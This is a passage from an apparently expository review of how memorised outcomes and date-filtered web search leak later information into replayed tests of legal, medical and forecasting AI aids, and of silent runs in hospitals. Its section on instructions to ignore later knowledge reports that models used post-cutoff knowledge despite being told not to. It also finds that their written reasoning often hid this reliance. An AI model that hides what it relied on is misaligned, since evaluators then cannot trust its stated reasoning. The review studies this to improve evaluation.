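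### Results for deployed models

Zhang and Stadie next looked for jumps in four commercial and open models. They compared each one with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have later cutoffs and so should show no jump at the dates in question. The last column shows the size of jump that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Estimated jump | Detectable jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
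| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | 0.053 |

None of the estimates differs significantly from zero, which is evidence against very heavy leakage. But these tests could easily have missed leakage as strong as in the twin experiment, where the planted outcomes caused a jump of 0.052, which is smaller than every figure in the last column.

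A more sensitive test found signs that GPT-5.5 remembered outcomes. ForecastBench archives forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known, so they cannot contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers to old questions with archived forecasts from two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The same test on GPT-5.4 found a drop of 0.037, which was not significant.

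The GPT-5.5 estimate depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Checks at dates where nothing should have changed also gave some significant jumps, the largest being 0.048, so statistical significance alone is weak evidence. But the GPT-5.5 jump of 0.078 is larger than any of these false alarms, and it barely changed when Zhang and Stadie adjusted for a gradual trend. The lower figure of 0.034 in the table does not contradict it, because the comparison models used there may remember some of the same outcomes, which would hide part of the leakage. These results are fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 remembers some outcomes from shortly before its cutoff, but they are not a good basis for correcting its scores on older cases.

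They also tried the design with a clean second model, GPT-5, as the comparison for Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3. All five did better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, by 0.006 to 0.060. After the adjustment, the estimates ranged from −0.034 to 0.020, and none was significantly above zero. Again, the smallest effects the test could reliably detect ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. Qwen's developer gives the model's training cutoff only as 2026, so Qwen may also remember outcomes from after July 2025. Equal leakage on both sides of that date would cancel out. When they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training ended in 2021, as the comparison, the estimate for Qwen rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

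The jump design worked on programming problems, where older models are known to have seen some of the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved about 9 percentage points more problems than expected just before their own cutoffs and showed no significant jump at other dates. But for GPT-5 the method gave an estimate of −12 points, probably because the comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the newest problems.

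### Tracing leaked claims in a model's reasoning

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, take a different approach, which is to examine the explanation that a model gives for its forecast. They split the explanation into separate claims and find out when each one first became public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims, to see how much each claim changes the forecast on average. This average is the claim's Shapley value, $\phi_i$. If $\ell_i$ is 1 for a claim that became public too late and 0 otherwise, the leaked share of the reasoning is

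$$\frac{\sum_i|\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

A forecast might depend on three claims. An old precedent moves it by 0.1, a question that a judge asked at the hearing moves it by 0.2, and a comment published after the ruling moves it by 0.3. Only the comment leaked, but the leaked share is $0.3/0.6$, or 50%, because it weights each claim by how far it moves the forecast.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,769 questions and told them to use only information from before a given date. On the 1,942 questions that the models might remember, the leaked share was 5.2% for Qwen, 2.7% for Kimi and 1.0% for Claude. On the 827 questions from after all three models' cutoffs, it was 0.6% or less, so the method rarely raises false alarms. When the models used a web search that was supposed to return only older pages, the share on these newer questions rose to between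 17% and 19%. The later information must have come from the search results, because the models could not have remembered it.

They also tried Qwen on three harder tasks. One was to forecast whether the side that brought the appeal would win in each of 100 US Supreme Court cases, using only information from before the ruling. The table shows how Qwen's scores changed when it also had to check its own reasoning for later information. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale.

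| Task | Leaked share before checking | Score before checking | Score after checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supreme Court rulings | 11.7% | 0.815 | 0.813 |
| Basketball players' salaries | 58.5% | 0.635 | 0.555 |
| Share returns in early 2020 | 26.0% | 0.704 | 0.602 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leakage hardly matters for the legal task, because precedents and written arguments are available well before a ruling. In contrast, nobody in December 2019 could have known how the pandemic would affect share prices.

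The legal result is weaker evidence than it looks because the method only examines claims the model writes down. A model that remembers a ruling could lean towards the right answer and justify it using only old precedents. The leaked share would then be zero, and checking the reasoning would not change the score. A comparison with Supreme Court cases decided after the model's training cutoff would be useful.

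*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) also tested whether a model depends on recognising cases, by altering the passages in CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about why a court cited an earlier case. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 73.8 on the original passages, 73.3 with fictitious case names and 72.3 without the citation. It still scored 41.7 when it saw only the citation, so it evidently knew many of the cases but hardly needed that knowledge. However, CaseHOLD tests understanding of legal texts, so these results don't show whether the model would rely on memory when forecasting a ruling.

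### A test on central-bank texts

Analysts use language models to read statements by the US Federal Reserve and forecast the economy. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested whether such models already know how the economy turned out. They named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked the models whether economic growth, as first reported, had been above 2%. The models saw no statement or data, so they could answer only from memory or by guessing.

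A model with no memory of the outcomes can still have an AUROC above 0.5, the level expected by chance. The researchers tested this with small models trained only on text from before a fixed date. One of them, whose training text ended in 2011, had an AUROC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards because its guesses about dates and periods happened to match the outcomes better than chance. The researchers conclude that models without memory can reach about 0.64 in this way, so a score of 0.6 is not evidence of memory.

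One study tested seven ordinary open models: four sizes of Qwen2.5, two of OLMo-2, and Mistral-7B. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.83, and six of the seven did significantly better than a set of models that could not have known the outcomes. Their memory seems fairly coarse. The models could tell years of strong growth from years of weak growth, but the data were too limited to show whether they remembered individual quarters.

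The study also tested a common method for checking whether a model was trained on a document, which measures how well the model predicts the document's wording. The training text of OLMo-2 is public, so the researchers could search it for passages from the Federal Reserve's documents. Among documents of the same type and year, the prediction scores did little better than chance at separating those in the training text from those that were not (AUROC 0.54). The scores mostly reflected a document's date and type. The last Federal Reserve document found in the training text dated from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. A model's knowledge of one kind of source can therefore end much earlier than its stated cutoff.

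Finally, the researchers used each model's reading of the statements to help forecast growth. Models that might remember the outcomes had errors between 0.9% larger and 3.4% smaller than those of the memory-free models. The test covered just 50 quarters, and the pandemic accounted for most of the error, so the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 9% to 13%. It therefore cannot show whether memory improved the forecasts. All seven models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how much the largest current models remember.

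### Contamination tests on medical cases

Tests on medical cases mostly use simpler methods. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* looked for signs that models had already seen the public exam questions it used, and estimated a contamination ratio of 25% for MedGemma-27B and 12% for Llama-3.3-70B. On 200 questions without such signs, both models gave noticeably fewer correct answers, but the quality of their written reasoning hardly changed. The drop in correct answers is consistent with the models having memorised some answers, though the 200 questions may also have been harder.

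Another test is to compare a model's results on published and private cases. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* tested models on 1,933 published radiology cases and then on private brain scans. The models ranked in much the same order on both, but some did worse on the private scans. A similar ranking helps someone choose between models, but it is weak evidence about their true accuracy, because leakage that helped all the models equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

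In some tests, the models could have seen every case during training. The 67 cases in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* came from textbooks published between 2020 and 2023, before the training cutoffs of all the models tested. The researchers point out that the models did worst at interpreting hearing tests, where remembering the textbooks should have helped. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but it doesn't show how much memorisation helped the models with their other answers.

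Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent of their 304 *New England Journal* cases, many of which appeared after the models' cutoffs. Such a reserve does not last long, because newer models have later cutoffs and may remember cases that older models could not have seen. The newest case in the collection that Buckley and colleagues used is from February 2025. That is after the May 2024 cutoff of OpenAI's o3 but before GPT-5.5's stated cutoff of December 2025, so GPT-5.5 could have seen every case in the collection.

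## Attempts to rebuild what could be known at the time

Even a model with no memory of a case can look up how it ended if it can search the web, as many legal and medical aids now can. To test such an aid on the appeal ruling of June 2024, researchers need to give it the web as it stood in April 2024, but nobody kept a complete copy.

Letting an aid search the web during a replay carries different risks in law and medicine. Courts publish their rulings, so a search can turn up the ruling itself. Nobody publishes the outcome of an ordinary hospital stay, so a search will rarely turn up the patient's diagnosis. But it may turn up things that no doctor knew at the time. Suppose a patient in 2019 had liver failure caused by a drug whose risk researchers discovered in 2021. An aid that reads a 2022 page about the risk will flag the drug at once. The replay then overstates how well the aid would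 do with today's patients, some of whom take drugs with risks that nobody has discovered yet.

### Web searches with a date limit

The simplest safeguard is to tell the search engine to return only pages from before the decision time. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches limited to dates before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. They did this with both Google and DuckDuckGo. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded how much information from after the opening date each page revealed.

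About a third of the pages contained information from after the date limit. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These figures may be somewhat too high. When the researchers graded 134 pages by hand, the model's grades matched theirs on 76%, and with 100 pages per question, even one false alarm per 1,000 pages would wrongly mark nearly 10% of questions as having a revealed answer. The examples still show that the problem is real. The questions in the table all opened in late 2021.

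| Route | Question | What the search returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated page | Will North Korea launch another intercontinental missile before 2024? | A missile database first published in 2017, with launches up to 2023 |
| Sidebar | The same question | A 2016 article next to a link about a launch in December 2023 |
| Wrong date | Will another country join NATO before 2024? | A page marked as last updated in 2020 that mentions Finland joining in 2023 |
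| Telling absence | Will the US and Iran go to war by 2024? | A timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that includes no war |

Legal and medical sources can leak later outcomes in the same ways. A legal database may add a notice to a 2022 judgment when a higher court overturns it in 2024. A drug's absence from a list of withdrawn drugs updated last month shows that it stayed on the market.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped. They asked gpt-oss-120b to forecast 93 questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. Each question had at least one page that revealed the answer.

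| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong or complete leaks | 4.8 | 0.108 |

A typical replay would probably gain less than this, because the researchers picked questions with a known leak and gave the model only leaking pages. An ordinary search would mix those five or so pages with dozens of harmless ones.

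Date limits work worst for old cases, because people have had more time to update the pages. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

Even when a page hasn't changed, its position in search results can reveal what happened later. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. They can't prove that later events changed the ranking, since nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018. But if later events did change it, a search for early reports about a drug may put the one report that turned out to matter at the top.

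### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

Some researchers try to deal with a model's memory by telling the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and about 470 yes-or-no questions. Some questions had an answer before every model's training cutoff, and the others got one only after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked perfectly, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

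The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores overall. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the models' training data includes so much about elections and wars. In this respect, a famous court case is probably more like an election than like a company's quarterly sales.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 compared with 0.064). When Li and colleagues also asked for written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067, although 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no later information. This is a reason to doubt any check that looks only at a model's written reasoning, including the one that found little leakage in Qwen's Supreme Court forecasts. Some violations were obvious, though, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that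 a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the decision.

The 52% may overstate the leakage, because events in 2025 are harder to foresee from January 2023 than events in 2023 are. Li and colleagues point out that human forecasters did about equally well on the two groups of questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But those forecasters made their predictions soon after each question opened, with access to the latest news.

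Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, had a worse score of 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that neither model could have seen. DeepSeek most likely used training data about those last months of 2024 despite the instruction. Asking a medical aid to answer as a doctor would have in 2019 is therefore a weak safeguard.

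### Cases that are in the test because they ended

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She died in 2022, so researchers in 2025 could include the question in a replay. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have known in 2025 that the answer was "yes". A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore work out that the answer is "no".

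Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, looked for similar questions in published datasets. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, needed no forecasting for this reason. These shares are small, and a model benefits only if it detects that it is in a replay.

A third dataset, by Dai and colleagues, had a worse problem because its developers used a language model to write questions from news reports. One question was whether a body would turn up inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. They call this estimate subjective, but they also trained a small language model from 2021 to answer the yes-or-no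 questions from their wording alone. It was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lawsuits have the same problem. Those that began in January 2025 and ended by December will mostly have been settled or dismissed early, because trials take longer. An aid that forecast "no trial" for all of them would be right about most of them. ProPublica's file of Florida defendants was similarly flawed because it included the most recent defendants only if the police had arrested them again.

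Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. For lawsuits, researchers could take every case filed in, say, 2018, once nearly all have ended. But this means using older cases, whose outcomes are more likely to leak through web searches and the model's memory.

### Frozen copies of the web

A safer way to provide search is to save the relevant pages before anyone knows the outcome, then let the model search only those pages. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) did this with tens of thousands of pages for each of several hundred questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a second edition with 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,100 pages for each. About 10% of the questions concern court cases and investigations.

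Because every model has the same pages available, researchers can detect fairly small differences between models, such as Brier scores of 0.131 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.151 for GPT-5.4. Researchers also have to prevent models from getting information from outside the archive. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays the news day by day, disables web search and the commands a model could use to download pages, and lets the model read only articles published up to the simulated date.

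Later information can still leak into the system that Wildman and Liptay used, because it uses a live Google search to order the stored pages. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid this by ranking the pages in their archive using only the archive's text.

The main drawback is that somebody has to save the pages in time, and for an appeal from 2024 it is too late to make a full copy. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, can fill some of the gaps, but *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that a model gets an error whenever it tries to open a page the archive never saved, and that the archive limits how many pages users can request.

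Lawyers and doctors can reconstruct what was known at a given time more easily than most, because many of their sources have reliable dates and rarely change. A law firm could build an archive of judgments published before April 2024, as long as it removed any notices the database added later. A hospital could do the same with journal articles, though it would also need the old versions of treatment guidelines.

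A frozen archive does not stop a model from using what it remembers from training. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on the October 2025 questions. The archive was then only about half a year old. FutureSearch, the company behind these tests, has since released a third edition with 2,386 questions.

### Screening pages one by one

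Where no frozen copy exists, researchers can let the aid search today's web and have another model filter each page before the aid sees it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on 61 questions. The models' scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 25 to 37 points with the filter on. One question asked for the highest price of Apple shares on a day in January 2026. GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure in all three attempts without the filter, but its answers were $1.49 to $2.99 too high with it.

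In a sample of full pages, the filter blocked all 41 that leaked, but also 14 that were safe. When it checked the short extracts in search results, it missed 2 of 26 leaks.

Another problem with the design is that the filter has access to the answer. It blocked a *Variety* article that predicted the Oscar nominations two days before the announcement, because one of the predictions was right. Suppose two law professors publish opposing forecasts before a ruling. The filter may block the correct forecast and let the wrong one through, which would make the aid look worse than it is.

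Wang and colleagues therefore use a model as a reviewer, which sees neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether the text was public before the given date. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. On a second check of 3,087 pages, with more effort, it found 14 leaks (0.5%) that it had missed the first time. This rate is low, but the same model did both checks and may have missed some leaks both times.

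*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) required two different models to agree on when each piece of news became public. Specialists checked 500 items and found that this reduced the share containing future information from 8.6% to 1.6%. Five of the eight remaining leaks were off by only one day. An error of that size hardly matters for the study's weekly forecasts, but it can matter in court cases, where a ruling may come the day after the last hearing.

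A low leak rate per item can also add up. If each item independently has a 1.6% chance of leaking, an aid that reads 50 items for one case has a 55% chance of reading at least one leak. Most leaks will not reveal the outcome, but a single page that does is enough to give a legal decision aid the answer.

Testing an aid without a search tool would avoid the leaks but could underestimate the aid. Wang and colleagues let eight models choose what to search for and read, and all eight improved, even though they could see only archived and screened pages. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) gave models old Reddit posts and found that these helped most of them, but only where people had discussed the event beforehand. Clean pages did not improve the forecasts in the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, but they tested only one older, fairly small model and gave it a fixed set of pages.

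### Models trained only on older text

Researchers can also address a model's memory of past outcomes by training it only on text from before a certain date. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly (2026) built a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024, with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents chat models with cutoffs as early as 1999.

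Restricting a model's training text to a cutoff date only works if the text is dated correctly. *DatedGPT* (2026) checks the dates by measuring how well each model predicts text from different years. For a model with a 2020 cutoff, text from after 2020 became steadily harder to predict, as expected if the model had seen none of it.

Such models are much smaller than the ones in commercial aids, and the researchers who built the chat models acknowledge that the date limit makes them less capable. The loss may be small for some narrow tasks. Kelly found that share portfolios based on the date-limited models performed close to portfolios based on models that had seen later text. But a hospital can't find out how good its own aid is by testing a different model. Date-limited models are more useful for comparison, for example as the clean second model in Zhang and Stadie's method for measuring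 leakage.

### Cases that ended after the model's release

Researchers who want to test the aid itself can choose cases that ended after its training. However, the developer's stated cutoff is not a reliable guide to when training ended. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023, and its answers denied any knowledge of later events. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. The date might have been a guess, since newspapers had reported in October that a meeting was planned. But some developers also collect user feedback after the main training data ends, which can add a little knowledge of later events.

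The release date is a safer limit, because a model that its developer leaves unchanged cannot have learned about events after its release. Developers can still add recent facts to the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. Testers therefore need to keep a fixed copy of those instructions too.

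Testing a model on new cases means waiting for them to end. If a model came out three months ago, a hospital may already have enough cases to test its sepsis warnings, but it can't yet test the model's forecasts of five-year cancer survival. A law firm would find few appeals that began and ended in that period, and those would be the quick ones. By the time the firm has a fair sample, the developer will probably have replaced the model. Paleka and colleagues also warn that success at short-range forecasts may not carry over to longer ones.

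The outcomes of these newer cases are also on the web, so an aid that can search still needs a frozen archive or a screening model. Wang and colleagues combined screened search with questions set on 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of all their models, but most of the models were released after that date. The researchers argue that none of the models knew the outcomes, because without search even the best scored only 55 on a scale where always answering 0.5 gives 50. That score rules out extensive memory of the outcomes, but the models could still have remembered a few.

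### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The surest way to prevent leakage is to record the aid's forecast before the outcome exists. ForecastBench does this with a regular supply of new questions, and so does *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that can use tools. Silent runs in hospitals and the website that forecasts pending cases at the European Court of Human Rights follow the same principle.

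Scores from different periods are hard to compare because the questions change. Chai and colleagues' forecasting system came 4th, 2nd, 1st and 6th in four successive weekly rounds of FutureX. A model can also look up human forecasts and copy them, which Paleka and colleagues say makes it circular to claim that the model matches people. A medical aid that reads the doctor's notes can copy the doctor's judgment in the same way.

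A good score on general questions is also weak evidence of how an aid will perform in medicine or law. In an early version of ForecastBench, half of the 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. A law firm would learn more by recording an aid's forecasts for its own pending cases.

AI systems have so far done worse in live tests than in replays. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, reports that as of May 2026 Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat individual AI systems on live questions. It adds that most claims of equal performance came from tests on old questions, and that nobody had reliably reproduced those results live. Newer models may have caught up. In the October 2026 replay by Wang and colleagues, the best three models scored slightly above the prediction market Polymarket, though on only 54 questions.

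Replays may be more reliable for comparing aids. Chai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between scores in their screened replay and scores on live questions. This is a rough estimate, based on 11 data points from only five forecasting methods. Even with a high correlation, replay scores could be too favorable if leaks help every aid equally.

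## Silent runs on live cases

Hospitals can record an aid's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, as live forecasting benchmarks do. In a silent run, the aid scores real patients while they are in hospital, but the staff treating them never see the scores. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several other names for this, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation".

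### How a silent run works

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs researchers' models inside the electronic record system at Stanford's hospital. A doctor can trigger a forecast by clicking something in the system, such as the button to sign a blood test order, or a timer can trigger forecasts for a whole ward every 15 minutes. The software fetches the patient's current data, runs the model, and stores the forecast with the time and the exact inputs. A second program looks up the outcome later. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge, it checks for a new admission once the 30 days are over.

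In the invented sepsis case, an aid that runs at 08:30 gets only what is in the record at 08:30, so researchers don't have to work out months later which entries staff had made by then. The discharge codes do not exist yet, and nobody has had time to correct or tidy the record. Researchers also have to choose patients by what they know at the time, so they can't leave out everyone who moved to another hospital the next day, as a replay might. Hiding the scores also prevents the aid from changing its own labels, as the visible alerts from Epic's sepsis model might have done.

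Silent runs share other problems with replays. The inputs may reflect a doctor's suspicion, a correct warning counts as a false alarm if treatment prevents the predicted outcome, and some outcomes go undetected because nobody tested for them. Reviewers who label the cases afterwards also know how they ended, unless the researchers ask doctors to record a judgement at the time. And because staff don't see the scores, a silent run can't show how they would respond to them.

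### The same model on stored and live data

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports an early measurement of how much a model's score changes between a replay and a silent run. The paper's model estimates each day how likely a hospital patient is to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. The researchers trained it on 175,934 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2013 and 2017.

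When replayed on 25,341 stays from July 2019 to June 2020, the model had an AUROC of 0.778 and a Brier score of 0.163. In a silent run on 26,864 stays from July 2020 to June 2021, its AUROC fell to 0.767 and its Brier score worsened to 0.189.

A year had passed between these tests, including much of the pandemic, so the patients and their care were different. The data also came by a different route. The replay used the hospital's research database, which receives data from the record system after a delay of a day to a week. The silent run needed fresher data, so the researchers built a faster connection that supplied most information within eight hours.

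To separate the two effects, the researchers extracted the same patients' data again after the silent run ended, this time from the research database.

| Patients | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database, afterwards | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live connection | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in the source of the data. The total loss in AUROC is therefore the sum of two parts:

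$$\underbrace{0.778-0.767}_{\text{total: }0.011}=\underbrace{(0.778-0.783)}_{\text{year: }-0.005}+\underbrace{(0.783-0.767)}_{\text{data source: }0.016}$$

The model would have ranked patients slightly better in the second year if the live data had matched the stored data. By contrast, the Brier score rose mainly because of the change of year, which added 0.023, while the data source added only 0.003.

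The gap was mainly due to the data source, as Ötles and colleagues conclude, but only when measured by AUROC. Even then the evidence is thin, because only 157 patients in the first year and 188 in the second caught the infection. The 95% confidence interval for the total loss in AUROC runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so the study is more valuable for its method than for its estimate.

The researchers calculated the Brier scores by comparing each patient's highest daily risk score with the outcome. Fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection, so a forecast of 0.6% for everyone would have had a Brier score of about 0.006. The model's risk scores were therefore far too high to use as probabilities in either year, although a hospital could still use them to rank patients.

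The labels also depended on doctors' decisions, even when the model ran on live patients. A patient counted as infected only after a positive test, and doctors tested only those they suspected of having the infection.

### Why stored and live data differ

The model has 8,070 yes-or-no inputs. For 77% of them, the live and stored values differed on at least one day for at least one patient, although only 20% differed more than 1% of the time.

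Some of the differences came from technical faults. The live system failed to run on 10 days, and a problem with the feed of admissions data delayed some information for weeks. The two routes also processed codes for patients' locations in the hospital differently, which the researchers could fix by using the same program for both.

Other differences arose because staff keep changing the record. A doctor may order a drug in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon, so the stored record shows a different treatment from the one the aid received as input at noon. The flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. A patient's recorded home address may also change during a stay as staff collect more information.

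To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues took the first half of the silent run and replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored versions. Replacing patients' past medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, more than any other group. This is surprising because records of past medications should no longer change, but the researchers had to combine both data sources to cover the most recent weeks. They suggest relying on inputs that change less, such as the drugs a nurse has given instead of those a doctor has ordered.

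A stored record can therefore contain later information even when every entry has an earlier date. If someone corrected a Monday entry on Thursday and the entry kept its original date, a check of dates would miss the change. To see what the record contained on Monday, researchers would need a log of every change or a copy of the database from that day.

### Newer comparisons

Corbin and colleagues tested twelve models that predict whether a blood test will give an abnormal result, which could help doctors avoid unnecessary tests. They compared the models' scores on stored data from 2015 to 2021 with their scores in a five-week silent run in early 2023. All twelve AUROCs fell, by between 0.01 and 0.08. The twelve results are not independent, because the models share many patients and one live connection, but they are stronger evidence of a real loss than the Michigan study. The researchers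 suggest the same two causes but do not estimate how much each contributed. The patients did change, with the average age of those having a magnesium test rising from 53 in the stored data to 62 in the silent run.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, report a much larger fall. Their model uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50 in the silent run, where it flagged every kidney. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. The researchers had first suspected changes in the children's ages and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for these hardly helped. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The researchers found and tested this fix on the same images, so a second silent run, in which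 a retrained model reached 0.91, is better evidence.

| What the model predicts | AUROC on stored data | AUROC in the silent run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *C. difficile* infection | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Abnormal blood tests (average of 12 models) | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Missed MRI appointments | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Surgery for a blocked kidney | 0.90 | 0.50, or 0.85 after the fix |

The figures for missed appointments come from *From prediction to practice*, which describes a 13-month silent run on 5,882 appointments. The model's most important input was the recorded reason for the scan. In most of the training years, staff had entered "None Given" for 13% to 15% of appointments, but that share later fell to about 5%. A change in how staff record the reason can make a model less accurate even if patients behave as before.

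Language models can do worse on live cases too. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On old notes, its F1 score for detecting current side effects was 0.92. In a three-month silent run on 884 new notes, its F1 score was 0.72. This second score also covers the system's answers about the cause of each side effect and how certain the doctor was. But the system had scored at least 0.92 on those questions on the old notes, so the broader measure probably doesn't explain most of the fall. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in the patients and in how doctors write notes.

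Some models perform about as well on live cases as on their test data. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one such model, which predicted long and short stays in a six-month silent run at the British children's hospital GOSH. Researchers may be more likely to write about a dramatic failure than an uneventful run, so these examples don't show how much performance typically drops.

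### A leak that passed two replays

*A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that Duke University's hospitals developed to predict whether a child would develop sepsis within the next six hours. It had an AUROC of 0.936 on the original test data. The researchers then applied a common safeguard, a test on later patients, and the AUROC barely changed, at 0.937 across 6,545 stays from January 2021 to June 2022.

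The researchers then ran the model silently for two months, scoring every patient every 15 minutes. They expected about two alarms a day but got about 30. The model raised an alarm for almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

The fault began with how the researchers prepared the records. They cut off the records of children with sepsis when the sepsis began, but kept the whole stay for everyone else. The records then averaged 39.6 hours for children with sepsis and 77.3 hours for the others. The model needed records of equal length, so the researchers padded each one with zeros to 168 hours.

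This alone need not have been a problem, because a prediction for the fifth hour could still have used only the first five. But the model included layer normalisation, a step that rescales values using their average. Here the average covered the whole 168 hours, zeros included. Suppose, to simplify, that every hour of real data counts as 1:

| Record | Hours of data | Average over 168 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
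| Typical child with sepsis, in a replay | 40 | 0.24 |
| Typical child without sepsis, in a replay | 77 | 0.46 |
| Any child who arrived an hour ago, live | 1 | 0.006 |

In a replay, the average at the fifth hour depended on the record's final length. The model learned to associate a low average with sepsis. In the silent run, every new arrival had a very low average, so the model raised an alarm for nearly all of them.

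The test on later patients missed the fault because the researchers had prepared those records in the same way and given each one to the model all at once. The model received data hour by hour only in the silent run, when it had no future hours to average. When the researchers retrained the model without layer normalisation, its AUROC on the stored data was 0.782. Its average precision fell from 0.44 to 0.01, which would make most of its alarms false.

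A more realistic replay could probably have found this fault too. *Needles in Needle Stacks* (2024) tested models that monitor signals from bedside equipment by feeding them continuous stretches of stored data as if the data were arriving live. The models did worse than in the ordinary test. At Duke, the same approach would have given the model one hour of data, then two, and so on. In Michigan, it would not have revealed the cancelled orders and late corrections, because the stored data no longer contained the original entries.

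The Duke team noticed the problem by counting alarms, before they needed to know which children had sepsis. A short silent run can therefore expose a serious technical fault, but measuring accuracy takes much longer when the outcome is rare. In Michigan, the AUROC was still uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction after a full year.

### How common silent runs are

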